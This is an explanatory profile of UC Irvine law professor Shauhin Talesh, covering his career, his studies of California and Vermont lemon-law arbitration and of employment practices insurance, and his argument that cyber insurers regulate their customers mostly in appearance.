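# Shauhin Talesh: career and research on insurance, organizations and law

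## Who is Shauhin Talesh, and how did he come to study insurance?

Shauhin Talesh is a professor of law at the University of California, Irvine, with affiliated professorships in sociology and in criminology, law and society. He studies what companies do with the laws meant to govern them, and is best known for his work on insurers' role in this. Insurers sell companies cover against discrimination claims and data breaches, along with advice on how to obey the law. Talesh argues that this advice ends up shaping what obeying the law means. His 2025 book applies that argument to cyber insurance, which covers the costs of data breaches, privacy violations and cyberattacks. On its faculty page, *Shauhin Talesh*, UC Irvine School of Law ranks him among the leading scholars of how organizations respond to law. His employer has an interest in praising him, but the outside bodies that have given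 him prizes and elected him to office seem to agree.

Talesh's field is sociolegal research, which uses the methods of the social sciences to study how law works in society. A sociolegal scholar studying a discrimination statute might ask what employers did after it passed, which workers complained, and who won. Other typical subjects include the gap between written law and actual practice, and the way frontline workers interpret rules. The field's clearest boundary is that it excludes doctrinal analysis, the close reading of statutes and judgments to work out what rule they lay down. Its members disagree about what else belongs, as Heyer, Rubin and Talesh (2025) acknowledged in their last *From the Editors*, after three years of running the field's main journal. Sociolegal articles also differ in form from law review articles. In their opening note as editors, also titled *From the Editors*,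 Heyer, Rubin and Talesh (2024) asked for a section on data and methods detailed enough for a reader to know exactly what the author did and why.

Within this field, Talesh works on insurance as regulation, the idea that insurers govern behaviour through prices, policy terms, exclusions and advice, much as a public regulator does through rules. A fire insurer, for example, can charge less for a warehouse with sprinklers, refuse to pay for a fire that started in a banned storage area, and send an engineer to point out bad wiring. These measures can change the warehouse without an order from any official. An insurer's influence is strongest where a business cannot borrow or sign a contract without cover, and weaker where the business can shop around or go uninsured. An insurer also has a financial reason to care about conduct only to the extent that it affects claims. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*,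 Talesh places cyber insurers in a long history of insurers acting as gatekeepers to products and services. He thinks they had unusual room to do so in the United States, which has a patchwork of federal and state privacy laws but no comprehensive federal one.

### Hartford, Los Angeles and Berkeley

Talesh earned a BA in criminology, law and society from UC Irvine in 1996, then went to law school at the University of Connecticut in Hartford, an old insurance town. *Risk and Responsibility*, Fisher and Smith's (2022) history of the law school, recounts that Hartford's insurers made their name by paying every claim after great fires in New York in 1835 and 1845, while competitors went bankrupt. The school came partly out of the industry. George Lillard, who founded it with Caroline Lillard in 1921, was a claims clerk at the Travelers insurance company and saw how useful legal training would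 be in a business built on liability.

By the late 1990s the school had an Insurance Law Center, an insurance law journal and a specialist master's degree. Talesh took both of his law degrees there. He earned the JD, the standard American professional degree, with highest honours in 2000 and the LLM in insurance in 2001. The Law and Society Association gives the same account of these degrees in *General Editor, Law & Society Review*. Fisher and Smith's list of foreign graduates of the master's programme starts in 2000, so Talesh was probably among its earlier students. He later took his doctorate at Berkeley.

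His most important teacher there was Tom Baker, who directed the Insurance Law Center from 1997 to 2008 and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania. *Tom Baker, JD*, a profile by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, describes research ranging from medical malpractice and health insurance to the history of insurance ideas and institutions. In the acknowledgments to his 2025 book, Talesh singles out Baker and the sociologist Lauren Edelman for special thanks. He writes that Baker's guidance in law school and afterwards gave him a "fundamental anchoring" in insurance law, policy and theory, but he values even more that Baker belonged to a small group of people who studied insurance from a law and society perspective. Talesh therefore encountered insurance early on as a social institution as well as a set of contracts for lawyers to interpret.

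The record from the time fits this acknowledgment, though acknowledgments tend to be generous and this one looks back a quarter of a century. Talesh's CV from early 2025, UC Irvine School of Law's *Shauhin Ahmadi Talesh*, lists eight law school subjects in which he earned the highest mark. Three are insurance courses, including one on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. His master's thesis, which he published as an article in 2002, was also on insurance. In it he argued that managed care organizations, the health plans that steer which doctors and treatments patients can use, should have to disclose their financial incentives. His connection with Baker has lasted too. They sat on the same panel about cyber insurers in March 2021, according to UConn School of Law's *Upcoming Symposia and Events*, and Baker's praise is on the cover of the 2025 book. Baker is therefore well placed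 to describe how Talesh's interests formed, but he is hardly independent when judging the work that followed.

He then worked in the law for six years. From July 2000 to July 2001 he clerked for Justice Flemming Norcott at the Connecticut Supreme Court, the state's highest court. Clerks help judges research cases and draft opinions. In September 2001 he joined the Los Angeles office of Foley & Lardner, a large American law firm where he had spent a summer as a student, and he worked in its commercial litigation department until June 2006.

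That year he left practice for the doctoral programme in Jurisprudence and Social Policy at UC Berkeley. The programme is part of Berkeley's law school but does not train people to practise law. Its students study legal ideas and institutions through history, economics, philosophy, sociology or political science, or do applied research on matters such as poverty, discrimination and criminal justice. Many are preparing to teach. UC Berkeley, in *Jurisprudence and Social Policy*, describes it as the first law and society programme of its kind in North America. Talesh earned his MA in 2008 and his PhD in 2011. One of his two fields was the political and sociological analysis of business organizations and law, in which he received a distinction.

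While still a student he won five prizes for the best graduate paper, from three different scholarly associations:

| Year | Association awarding the prize |
|---|---|
| 2007 | American Political Science Association (law and courts) |
| 2008 | American Sociological Association (sociology of law) |
| 2010 | American Political Science Association (law and courts) |
| 2011 | American Sociological Association (sociology of law) |
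| 2011 | Law and Society Association |

These are student competitions, so the results don't show how the papers compared with established scholars' work. Still, he satisfied both political scientists and sociologists twice, which is unusual because the two groups tend to want different things from a paper.

Talesh's dissertation dealt with car manufacturers and consumer protection law, and none of this doctoral work was about insurance. His CV on the UC Irvine School of Law website lists no publications on insurance between the 2002 article on managed care and *Insurance Law as Public Interest Law* in 2012. In effect he came to the subject twice, first in Hartford and again once he had a university post, when he combined it with the way of studying companies he had learned at Berkeley. He hopes the 2025 book illustrates what can come of combining the two subfields.

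### Posts at Irvine and abroad

UC Irvine School of Law hired Talesh as an assistant professor in July 2011 and made him a full professor in July 2016. Since 2014 he has also directed its Law and Graduate Studies Program. In that role he advises students pursuing a law degree alongside another graduate degree, especially those combining a JD with a PhD, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Professor Shauhin Talesh, California Fellow, Named Co-Editor*. His advisees have come from fields including philosophy, economics, public health and urban planning. He also co-founded a program at Irvine for graduate students interested in law, society and culture.

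He regularly teaches civil procedure (the rules by which lawsuits run), insurance law and policy, and a course on interdisciplinary approaches to law. Irvine's law students have voted him professor of the year for first-year teaching four times, in 2018–19, 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2024–25. The Association of American Law Schools named him a teacher of the year in 2022. Since 2019 he has also been faculty athletic representative, speaking for the faculty in the university's dealings with the body that runs American college sport.

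He has held three visiting posts. In June and July 2017 he was at Sciences Po in Paris, in a laboratory that evaluates public policies. That June he and Jérôme Pélisse organized a small conference in Lyon on legal intermediaries, the people and bodies that interpret a law for those who must obey it, and they published an article on them in 2019. In the spring of 2022 he was the William T. Barker Distinguished Visiting Professor of Insurance Law at Berkeley, where he taught a course on insurance, regulation and inequality. In June and July 2023 he was a distinguished visiting professor at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro. His Brazilian work includes a 2023 article with Pericles Goncalves Filho on how insurers can regulate infrastructure projects through surety bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will carry out a job. Talesh reports that he wrote and revised parts of the 2025 book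 during all three stays.

### Offices, honours and the *Law & Society Review*

Talesh has held elected office in both of his fields, insurance law and the sociology of law. In 2019–20 he chaired the insurance law section of the Association of American Law Schools, after terms as its treasurer, secretary and chair-elect. In 2020–21 he chaired the sociology of law section of the American Sociological Association, which had twice awarded him its annual student prize. In 2022 he became a Fellow of the American Bar Foundation, a legal research institute. The fellowship is an honour rather than a research post. Existing members nominate candidates, the foundation's board selects them, and membership is limited to one percent of the lawyers licensed in each jurisdiction.

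His most influential position was probably co-editor of the *Law & Society Review*, the Law and Society Association's flagship journal, whose editors decide in practice what counts as a contribution to the field. He took up the role in 2023 with Katharina Heyer and Ashley Rubin, both of the University of Hawai‘i. All three read each paper that had been through peer review, and they expected to accept between 5 and 10 percent of submissions. In their opening note, they listed insurance law among the subjects the journal had overlooked or underrepresented, which suggests that the group Baker belonged to in the 1990s had not grown very large.

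Heyer, Rubin and Talesh began to accept purely theoretical articles, and took seven, though the journal had previously insisted on original data. They revived a "reject and resubmit" decision, which let authors revise promising but unready papers before any reviewer saw them. They also held online office hours and let authors publish translations of their articles. Of the 50 regular articles in their three volumes, 18 were about countries other than the United States. They were less sure about their central policy that every article should speak to the whole field and not just to one specialism, and in their last note they asked openly whether it had been the right move for the journal.

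Talesh's three-year term as co-editor ended at the start of 2026, and in February UC Irvine (2026) announced the new editors, Bill Maurer, Justin Richland and Lee Cabatingan, who are also at Irvine. In August 2026, the UC Irvine School of Law faculty page still listed him as co-editor. The page's list of honours also has him still serving on the editorial board of *Law & Social Inquiry* and still holding a university innovation fellowship, but his older CV has the board position ending in 2020 and the fellowship in 2022. The biography at the top of the faculty page agrees with the CV about the editorial board, and the CV's dates are very likely right.

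Alongside all of these, Talesh has been committed to New Legal Realism, a movement that began around 2000 and tries to bring social science into legal scholarship without distorting either. It is named after the legal realists of the 1930s, law professors who objected to analysing legal doctrine without looking at its context or its likely results. The newer group worries most about translation between disciplines. In its own statement, the project rejects the assumption that lawyers can simply pick up a finding from social science and use it, since each discipline has its own aims and its own idea of what counts as knowledge. It also insists that interviews and observation belong beside statistics. This set it apart from the Society for Empirical Legal Studies, a group founded at about the same time whose journal still prints almost only quantitative work, as Bryant Garth explains in *New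 Legal Realism and Empirical Legal Studies in the United States*, for Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies. Garth, a colleague of Talesh's at Irvine who took part in the early debates, adds that the movement's leaders tend to have both a law degree and a social science degree, as Talesh does.

Talesh has chaired the project's board since 2021. That year he also published the *Research Handbook on Modern Legal Realism*, which he edited with Heinz Klug and Elizabeth Mertz, one of the movement's central figures. Its first part traces several realist traditions, from the American East Coast and Midwest to Europe, Africa and Latin America. Besides the introduction, which he wrote with the other two editors, Talesh contributed a chapter called *Planet of the Insurers*, about how insurers influence law and people's access to justice.

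## How did he come to argue that companies and insurers shape the law?

Talesh's argument about insurers grew out of one that Lauren Edelman had already made about employers. Edelman, who supervised his dissertation, *Manufacturing Consumer Protection Law*, wanted to explain why discrimination was still common in American workplaces when so many employers had adopted policies against it. In the book *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) explains this with a theory called legal endogeneity. Something is endogenous if it comes from inside a system, and she argues that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

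### How a grievance procedure becomes the law

Employers' grievance procedures show how companies can shape the law. Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination at work, is vague and largely leaves employers to work out how to comply. Drawing on Edelman, Talesh notes in *A New Institutional Theory of Insurance* (2015) that the regulations under it require employers to report the composition of their workforce but not to make any particular change to personnel policies. An employer that wants to look law-abiding therefore takes visible steps, such as writing a policy, opening an equal opportunity office and setting up an internal grievance procedure. Personnel managers, consultants and in-house lawyers spread the idea at conferences and training sessions, until people expect any responsible company to have a grievance procedure.

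In 1993 Edelman and two colleagues published a study of the people who ran complaint procedures at ten large organizations. These handlers often did not know the law well, took little interest in formal legal rights and chose not to invoke legal principles. They could treat sexual harassment as a personality conflict. For example, if an employee reported that her supervisor was harassing her, a handler might move her to another team and record a clash of temperaments. The company's files would then show that it had received a complaint and resolved it.

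If an employee sues under Title VII, the company can show the court its grievance procedure. Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. This gives the managers' version of compliance legal force, and lawyers will then tell other employers that they need a grievance procedure to comply with Title VII.

Talesh took from Edelman the question of how organizations decide what counts as complying with the law, whereas most research on regulation examines whether companies comply. They wrote about this question in their 2011 chapter, *To Comply or Not to Comply – That Isn't the Question*. Talesh writes in his 2025 book that part of his framework derives from her work, though his own went in different directions. He wrote the introduction to the *Law & Society Review*'s 2023 memorial issue for her.

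### Lemon laws

The dissertation tested the theory on American lemon laws, a subject far removed from civil rights. These laws entitle the buyer of a car that keeps breaking down to a refund or a replacement if the manufacturer can't fix it. For *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (2009), Talesh went through about 4,000 pages of California's legislative records from 1970 to 2006. He used the roughly 1,500 pages he found relevant to trace how each bill changed before becoming law and what manufacturers and consumer groups had said about it. He also read the four published court decisions that interpreted the key provision.

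Senator Alfred Song, the sponsor of California's first warranty statute, passed in 1970, wanted to give consumers "legal weapons". A buyer could sue for a refund or a replacement, and a manufacturer that broke the law wilfully could face a penalty of up to twice the damages. But manufacturers were liable only after a "reasonable number of attempts" at repair, and the statute did not define the phrase. Through the 1970s car makers rarely admitted that they had made enough attempts, so refunds were rare. Meanwhile they set up their own panels to hear complaints. These usually had three to five members, often including representatives of the manufacturer and its dealers.

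In 1982 the legislature defined the phrase for cars. Four attempts to fix the same defect, or more than 30 days in the repair shop, were enough if they fell within the first year or 12,000 miles. By then the manufacturers had been telling legislators that their panels were quick, informal and good for customers. The legislature wrote the panels into the statute, and Talesh found no sign that it had formally reviewed them. A buyer whose manufacturer had a qualifying panel now had to use it before suing or lose the benefit of the new definition in court. If the buyer lost there and then sued, the manufacturer could use the panel's findings as evidence.

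The panels were much less generous than the statute. In 600 cases from 1990, buyers asked for a refund from panels run by the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organization. About 25 percent of the cases ended in an award that a court could have made. Another 57 percent ended with the manufacturer getting one more chance to repair the car, which was not a remedy under the statute. In Toyota's and Hyundai's programs in northern California, 25 of 250 buyers got a full refund between 1988 and 1991. A law firm that represented car buyers compiled these figures to argue against the panels, but it took them from a Bureau lawyer's letter and a court deposition, so they are probably sound. They don't show how many of the buyers had a good case.

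Manufacturers also fought to keep the panels informal. When Assemblywoman Sally Tanner proposed in 1987 that the state should certify them, General Motors objected that arbitrators would need training in the lemon law. About 1,000 people arbitrated for the company in California, and at most 250 were lawyers. A weaker version of her bill passed, which let arbitrators decide which standards to apply. In 1991 the Assembly voted 72 to 0 to stop buyers from suing until they had gone through a panel, and Tanner barely got the bill withdrawn before the Senate's final vote. A few years later, California's appeal judges praised the panels for keeping disputes out of court.

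Talesh agrees that this was partly lobbying, but he adds that manufacturers built the panels first, in the 1970s, when they were at little risk of having to buy cars back. They later lobbied for what had become normal practice in their industry. He also thinks they sincerely believed the panels were better for consumers. The records support his order of events but are weaker evidence about motives, since a company might well set up a complaints panel to head off a stricter law.

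### California and Vermont compared

The 2009 article could not show whether a different kind of forum would have treated buyers better. Talesh took up this question in *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (2012), which compared two states with similar lemon laws. In California, manufacturers paid for the forums and outside organizations ran them. Vermont also allowed private forums, but offered buyers a state board of three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert, all appointed by the governor. Talesh attended four training sessions for California arbitrators over 18 months and conducted 59 interviews across the two states. Vermont had no formal training, so he asked the board's members and staff how they had learned the job.

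The same legal ideas took on different meanings in the two systems. California's trainers taught that an arbitrator who questioned the parties to draw out facts was no longer neutral. Vermont's board members thought they had to ask questions to be fair, because a manufacturer's representative had usually been to hearings before and the buyer had not. Trainers in California discouraged arbitrators from using independent technical experts because of the time and cost, while Vermont had an expert on the board. California arbitrators learned to have "empathy not sympathy" and to set aside the buyer's feelings. In Vermont, members thought a buyer's distress could help them judge how badly a defect affected the use of the car. One California organization advised giving each side twenty minutes to present its case, after some manufacturers complained that consumers took too long.

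The outcomes differed too. *Institutional and Political Sources of Legislative Change* (2014) reports that from 1996 to 2007, buyers got a full refund or a replacement in 59 percent of cases in Vermont and 30 percent in California. Talesh does not claim that the forums caused the gap. Two states are a small sample, and neither program would let him see the original complaints, so he could not check that the cases were alike. The share that settled before a hearing was almost the same (28 percent in Vermont and 30 percent in California), which makes one rival explanation less likely. He also reports that private forums across the country had results like California's, and that buyers did better in the 13 states with a public one.

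The remedies available in each state may explain part of the gap more simply than the arbitrators' training does. Vermont's board could award only a refund or a replacement. California's arbitrators could compromise, and about half of the buyers who won there got something smaller, such as another repair. This still supports Talesh's view that the design of a forum matters, but it would mean that business values explain less of the gap than he argues.

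The 2014 article also examines why the states diverged. When Vermont's legislators took up the issue in the 1980s, consumer advocates and car dealers had the most influence. They gave up a right to go to court in exchange for the state board. Manufacturers' forums spread to all fifty states, but whether they had a public competitor depended on politics.

### Employment insurance

In all of this work, companies interpret the laws that apply to them. Talesh next looked at insurers, which are outsiders that interpret the law for companies. Employment practices liability insurance covers employers against claims such as discrimination, harassment and wrongful dismissal. Insurers first sold it in 1991, and by about 2012 more than 55 companies offered it, with premiums of roughly $1.6 billion a year in the United States. Edelman and others had studied personnel managers and in-house lawyers but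 had paid little attention to insurers.

People in the industry did not want to give formal interviews, so for *Legal Intermediaries* (2015) Talesh attended four national industry conferences over two years. Each drew some 45 to 65 insurers, brokers, lawyers and consultants. He held 29 short interviews at the conferences and also analysed four webinars, three industry guides, three manuals on preventing losses, and the insurance policies.

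He found that insurers and their consultants played up the danger of employment lawsuits and then offered ways to reduce it. They encouraged employers to adopt written policies and procedures. Red Bank Legal (2017), a law firm's blog, reports his list of the services that came with the insurance: checks on anti-discrimination practices, compliance audits, templates for contracts and staff handbooks, and legal hotlines.

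Talesh acknowledges that all of these could help employees. A clear handbook may stop a manager from breaking the law. But he worries that insurers think of discrimination law as a source of risk, meaning the risk of claims. An insurer gains when fewer employees sue and when those who do sue lose. Discrimination that nobody complains about costs it nothing. Good documentation makes a claim easier to defend against whether or not the employee was right, so advice that serves the insurer well may do little to make a workplace fair. Preventing discrimination also prevents claims, but an insurer may find it cheaper to make claims easier to defend against.

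The study can't settle that, because Talesh had no data on what employers did with the advice or on whether the insurance led to more or less discrimination. In November 2017 he put his case to the general public in the *Washington Post*, under the title *When companies buy harassment insurance, they're not protecting the victims*. The title fits his evidence if it describes what the insurance is for, but it goes further than the 2015 study if it describes the insurance's effects.

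### The new institutional theory of insurance

In the same year as the employment study, Talesh gave his general account a name, the new institutional theory of insurance. It comes from a branch of sociology called new institutionalism, which holds that organizations often do things because others like them do, and not only because they have weighed the costs and benefits. The 2015 version had a good deal to say about how insurers influence the laws that regulate insurers. The 2025 book is more concerned with the laws that bind their customers, and describes a sequence:

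1. The law is unclear. It may be ambiguous, complicated or new, and the government relies on private organizations to help work out what it requires.
2. Insurers step in as legal intermediaries and sell advice on compliance along with the policy.
3. Risk and managerial values colour the advice. Insurers care about the chance and cost of a claim, and their customers want to keep their freedom to manage.
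4. The result is a set of symbolic structures, such as policies, procedures and services that look like compliance but may do little for the law's purpose.
5. Public bodies defer. Legislators and regulators come to accept the insurers' practices as a sensible standard, without evidence that they work.

The research up to 2015 supports some of these steps better than others. The employment study provides direct evidence for the second and third. The lemon law research documents in detail how legislators and judges deferred to car makers, not insurers. Talesh's other examples of insurers influencing public bodies, including through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (the organization of state insurance regulators), mostly concern rules for the insurance industry itself. He relies heavily on his later work on cyber insurance to support the whole sequence, from an unclear law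 about insurers' customers to deference by the state.

Talesh calls Edelman's theory a jumping-off point, and he changes it in four places:

| | Edelman | Talesh |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the law | The employer's own managers and lawyers | Insurers, brokers and consultants from outside |
| Values that shape the interpretation | Managerial | Managerial and risk-based |
| What is symbolic | The employer's policies and procedures | The insurer's oversight as well |
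| Who defers | Courts | Legislatures, regulators and private standard-setters |

The shift from companies to insurers as interpreters of the law matters most. An employer that runs its own grievance procedure is judging itself, so a lenient procedure would be no surprise. An insurer has to pay for its customers' mistakes, which in principle should make it a stricter judge than the customer, and perhaps a better one than the state.

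### Ben-Shahar and Logue's case for insurers

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made roughly this argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In Talesh's summary, they argue that insurers have better information and more commercial skill than public bodies, and use both to make their customers behave more safely. They conclude that insurers are better regulators than agencies, legislatures or courts.

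Talesh objects that most of this work is economic theory and that few scholars have observed what insurers do. He also objects that it treats the law as fixed by courts and legislatures, so that insurers can only respond to it well or badly. If insurers help decide what compliance means, a company can satisfy its insurer, and even its regulator, without solving the problem the law was meant to solve.

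Both positions seem right about different kinds of harm. A burnt warehouse produces a claim whatever lawyers do, so the insurer's interest in fewer claims is close to the public's interest in fewer fires. Discrimination produces a claim only if somebody sues, so an insurer can reduce claims without reducing discrimination. Other research that Talesh cites fits this pattern. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland found that European kidnap insurers focus on containing the crime, while American liability insurers focus on reducing liability. Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers of company directors could discourage wrongdoing but seldom do.

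Ben-Shahar and Logue also compare insurers with public agencies, and most of Talesh's evidence doesn't address that comparison. He shows that insurers fall short of a law's aims, but not that a public agency would come closer to them. His best comparison of private and public control is between California and Vermont, which favours the public side but doesn't involve insurance. On employment insurance, he gives good reasons to doubt that insurers are better regulators than public agencies, but he doesn't show that they are worse.

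### Health coverage and football

Talesh has since applied these ideas to other fields. With Anna Kirkland and Angela Perone, he published two articles on transgender patients' health coverage. In the longer one, published in the *Law & Society Review* in 2021, they treat "medical necessity", the test that health plans use to decide which care to pay for, as something people construct rather than a plain medical fact. The term suits his approach because it is another vague phrase on which someone's rights depend.

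In 2024 he and Spencer Levitt published *A Mile Wide but an Inch Deep*, an article on racism in international football that applies the idea of symbolic compliance to the sport. Talesh had presented an earlier version as a "new institutional theory of international football". UC Irvine School of Law lists a follow-up from spring 2026 on racism and the brand of FIFA, football's world governing body.

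## What is his evidence that cyber insurers regulate mostly in appearance?

Cyber insurance is the main test of Talesh's theory. He calls cyber insurers symbolic regulators, meaning that they appear to oversee compliance but do little in practice to achieve the law's aims. He has good evidence that insurers demanded little of their customers in the late 2010s. It is less clear that this was still true after ransomware losses rose, and he has no direct measure of whether insured companies suffer fewer breaches.

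### What a cyber policy includes

Most cyber policies pay for two kinds of loss, as Currat, Perry and Yong explain in *Cyber insurance unpacked* (2026), a survey of the market for the Bank for International Settlements. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach and restoring data, income lost while systems are down, and ransoms. Third-party cover pays for claims by others, such as lawsuits by customers whose data was stolen, and can also pay a regulator's fine where the law allows. Policies commonly exclude war, attacks by states, and failures of infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Policyholders worldwide paid $15.3 billion in premiums in 2024, about two thirds of it in North America.

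Insurers also offer services to prevent breaches. Talesh lists staff training, templates for security policies, password and virus-scanning tools, about five hours of advice from a security engineer, and drills for responding to an attack. Some security firms that work with insurers also block traffic from internet addresses that criminals are currently using.

After a breach, the customer can call a hotline and reach a lawyer known as a breach coach. The lawyer works out which states' notification laws apply and often guides the choice of other specialists, such as forensic investigators, public relations firms, and companies that watch for fraud against people whose data was stolen. The insurer has usually approved them all in advance. A company without security staff can get most of the help it needs with one call.

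### From "compliance managers" to symbolic regulators

Talesh first wrote about these services at length in a 2018 article in *Law & Social Inquiry*. He described insurers as "compliance managers" for businesses because they influenced how a company prepared for and responded to a breach, as well as paying for the damage. In *The Technologization of Insurance*, Talesh and Cunningham (2021) found that big data and artificial intelligence were changing how insurers priced and sold cover but doing little to improve customers' security. The 2025 book extends this conclusion to the insurers' services and their influence on law.

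Talesh's co-author, Bryan Cunningham, is a cybersecurity and privacy lawyer and a former deputy legal adviser to the White House National Security Council. At the time of the article, he directed UC Irvine's cybersecurity policy institute. Talesh, who knew insurance and the sociology of organizations, says Cunningham's knowledge of security and privacy law shaped and often reshaped his views. The Herman P. and Sophia Taubman Foundation, Cunningham's institute and the university's innovation centre supported the research. Talesh and Cunningham list no insurer among their funders, though they depended on people in the industry agreeing to talk to them.

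For the book, Talesh used material that he collected between 2016 and 2022, some of it with collaborators:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interviews with underwriters, brokers, lawyers, data sellers and others | 70, lasting 60 to 90 minutes each |
| National cyber insurance conferences | 8, over five years |
| Commercial database of cyber incidents | More than 90,000 records, tested with 300 simulations |
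| Risk management services | More than 30 |
| Insurance policies | 26 |
| Application forms | 60, dating from 2011 to 2019 |

The book and the earlier articles draw on the same data. The 2021 article already used 60 interviews, the conferences and a purchased data set. The book therefore presents the same evidence at greater length and does not independently confirm the articles' conclusions. The evidence is still unusually broad, and it let Talesh compare what insurers told him with what they asked on their forms and promised in their contracts.

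### From the application form to the premium

A company that wants cyber insurance first fills in a form about its security. The form matters because insurers have few past claims to help them predict future ones. Talesh judged that two thirds of the 60 forms did not cover security practices in a way that an insurer could follow up or verify. More than three quarters had a question about whether the company kept personal information, but only two required proof of its privacy practices. Only 17 had a question about how long the company's systems would take to recover from an attack. None had a question about internet-connected devices, though many of his interviewees thought such questions essential.

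One of Talesh's interviewees, a lawyer and former chief information security officer, described renewing his company's policy, which involved a form with about 40 questions. The year before, someone had answered "yes" to having a written security plan, a plan for responding to incidents and an annual risk assessment. He discovered that this person hadn't known the answers and had assumed "yes" was correct. He changed the answers to "no" and warned the finance chief that the premium would probably rise or the cover shrink. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower premium, and nobody asked why the answers had changed.

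This is one company's experience, and premiums were falling across the market, so the lower price doesn't prove that the insurer ignored the answers. It is harder to explain why nobody asked about them. Insurers told Talesh that they rarely check a small company's form unless the company makes a claim. If they then find a false answer, they can refuse to pay, which protects their money but comes too late to prevent the breach.

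Many insurers supplement the form with a security scan. Firms such as BitSight examine a company's internet-facing systems from outside and give it a score. Several of Talesh's interviewees doubted these scores. The scan does not show what is happening inside the network, or how well another firm protects data that the company has sent it. It can also count a trap that the company has set for attackers as a weakness. Several insurers and brokers said that they often didn't mention the scan to applicants or disclose the results, which applicants could have used to fix real problems. One insurer and forensic expert challenged Talesh to find a single underwriting guideline that tied a BitSight score to a price or a refusal to insure.

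Artificial intelligence entered the industry mainly through the firms that supply these scores. They applied machine learning to scan results, data from the dark web (where criminals often trade stolen information) and signs of how employees felt about their company, to predict how likely a breach was and how much it would cost. Insurers used similar tools to quote prices to small businesses almost instantly, to spot claims likely to become expensive, and to compare the wording of thousands of policies. Most people in the industry told Talesh that AI was still at an early stage. They were speaking largely in 2019 and 2020, so his findings are of little use for judging the systems insurers use today. Currat and colleagues describe a shift since then from fixed questionnaires towards continuous assessment.

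Brokers, who help companies choose cover, also relied on databases of past losses. Talesh bought access to one and ran 300 simulations to see what buyers would be shown. In one, a construction company with revenue between $100 million and $250 million was considering $1 million of cover. Two companies in its peer group had losses above that limit, of about $1.55 million and $18.6 million, so the database showed an average loss of $9.08 million above the limit. Without the larger loss, the figure would have been $0.55 million. Most of the simulations were skewed in the same way, and he concludes that brokers use the database to nudge clients into buying more cover.

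He accepts that including extreme losses in the calculation is not wrong in itself. A buyer choosing a limit should probably care most about the rare enormous loss, and the same screen showed that $1 million would have covered 92 percent of the recorded losses. The better objection is that an average of two such different numbers means very little. The database also mixed estimated losses with actual ones without explaining the estimates. Brokers could use it to sell cover, but it had almost no information about the victims' security, so buyers couldn't use it to work out how to avoid a breach.

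Insurers told Talesh that they didn't demand more because the market was "soft", meaning that they were competing hard for customers, and a company that disliked one insurer's conditions could go to another. According to one broker, each new competitor led insurers to drop another question from their forms. Insurers also rarely offered meaningful discounts for better security. Large companies often got meetings with the insurer's engineers, while those with revenue below $250 million usually got a form and perhaps a scan. A broker who earned 15 percent of a small company's premium might make a few hundred dollars, which would not pay for much advice. This seems to be Talesh's most convincing explanation, since it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or foolish. It also implies that insurers might behave differently in a different market.

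### Why customers leave the services unused

The services offered before a breach have the best chance of preventing one, but few customers use them. A former broker and underwriter told Talesh that fewer than 10 percent did, and more than one risk manager said the same. These are industry estimates, and no insurer gave him a count. Still, the interviewees broadly agreed, including people whose firms sold such services.

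Some customers didn't use the services because they feared that the insurer would use what it learned to reject a later claim. Large companies often had better tools already. Others didn't expect a breach, or meant to look into the services and never did. A security expert pointed out that nobody can put $120,000 worth of protection into a policy with a $20,000 premium, so what insurers offer tends to be cheap and generic. Insurers didn't make customers use the services because they feared losing business. They kept adding new services anyway, because brokers asked for them and having them helped to close sales.

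The claim that insurers regulate mostly in appearance fits their help after a breach less well, because customers regularly use that help. Talesh gives it little weight because it comes too late to prevent the breach. He also reports complaints about the insurers' chosen law firms, which handle many cases at a discount and often give them to junior lawyers. Some insurers pay less, or nothing, if the customer picks another firm. But by his own account, state privacy laws are largely about notifying people after a breach. A lawyer who gets the right notices to the right people serves one of the main aims of those laws, even if the company's security does not improve.

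### How insurers' advice becomes the standard

Insurers could use their contracts to make customers obey privacy law, but Talesh found little sign that they did. Of the 26 policies, 15 mentioned HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information, but only one included anything about how to comply with it. None offered an incentive for obeying privacy law. Insurers agreed to cover fines and penalties in almost every circumstance where the law allowed it, and only one policy excluded deliberate failures to comply.

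Cyber insurers' influence comes through advice. California's privacy law, in force since 2020, lets residents sue over a breach only if the company failed to maintain "reasonable" security, but it does not define the word. Most cases settle, so judges seldom define it either. That leaves insurers, security firms and the lawyers who work with them to decide what counts as reasonable, which they mostly do by looking at what other companies do. Talesh objects that nobody checks whether those measures work.

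His main example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In February 2015 the health insurer Anthem announced that hackers had stolen personal information about some 79 million people. Law firms connected with cyber insurers then urged health care companies to adopt multi-factor authentication, although HIPAA didn't require it. One privacy lawyer told Talesh that about four years later, state attorneys general, insurance departments and the federal office that enforces HIPAA were asking about it. The lawyer now tells clients that multi-factor authentication is the standard of care.

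The story illustrates how private advice can turn into an official expectation, though it relies on one lawyer's account, and banks had used the measure long before. It does not illustrate symbolic regulation well, because multi-factor authentication makes stolen passwords much less useful, and Talesh cites a federal report that treats it as basic protection. If this is how insurers influence the law, some of their influence is welcome. Talesh allows that standards developed in this way may sometimes be the best available.

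Talesh also points to the federal government's repeated hopes that insurers would improve cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security discussed this with insurers in 2012, and in March 2020 a commission created by Congress recommended using insurance for the same purpose. These are weaker examples of deference than Edelman's judges, who accepted grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, because officials can hope that insurers will raise standards without treating an insured company as compliant. Ohio's legislature went further and gave companies some protection from lawsuits if they follow recognized security standards, but one of these is the framework of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Talesh makes a more direct argument about the bodies that supervise insurers. He reports that state regulators and private rating agencies build their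 own systems with the data that insurers and security firms use, including data he considers unreliable.

### Other research and the rise in ransomware

Trey Herr, who studies cybersecurity policy, was more hopeful in a 2021 article. He argued that insurers have a financial motive to set and enforce security standards, and that they can spot trends across many customers and might in time discover new best practices. Herr was mostly describing what insurers could do, so Talesh's findings don't refute him, but they suggest that a financial motive is not enough when a stricter insurer loses customers to its rivals.

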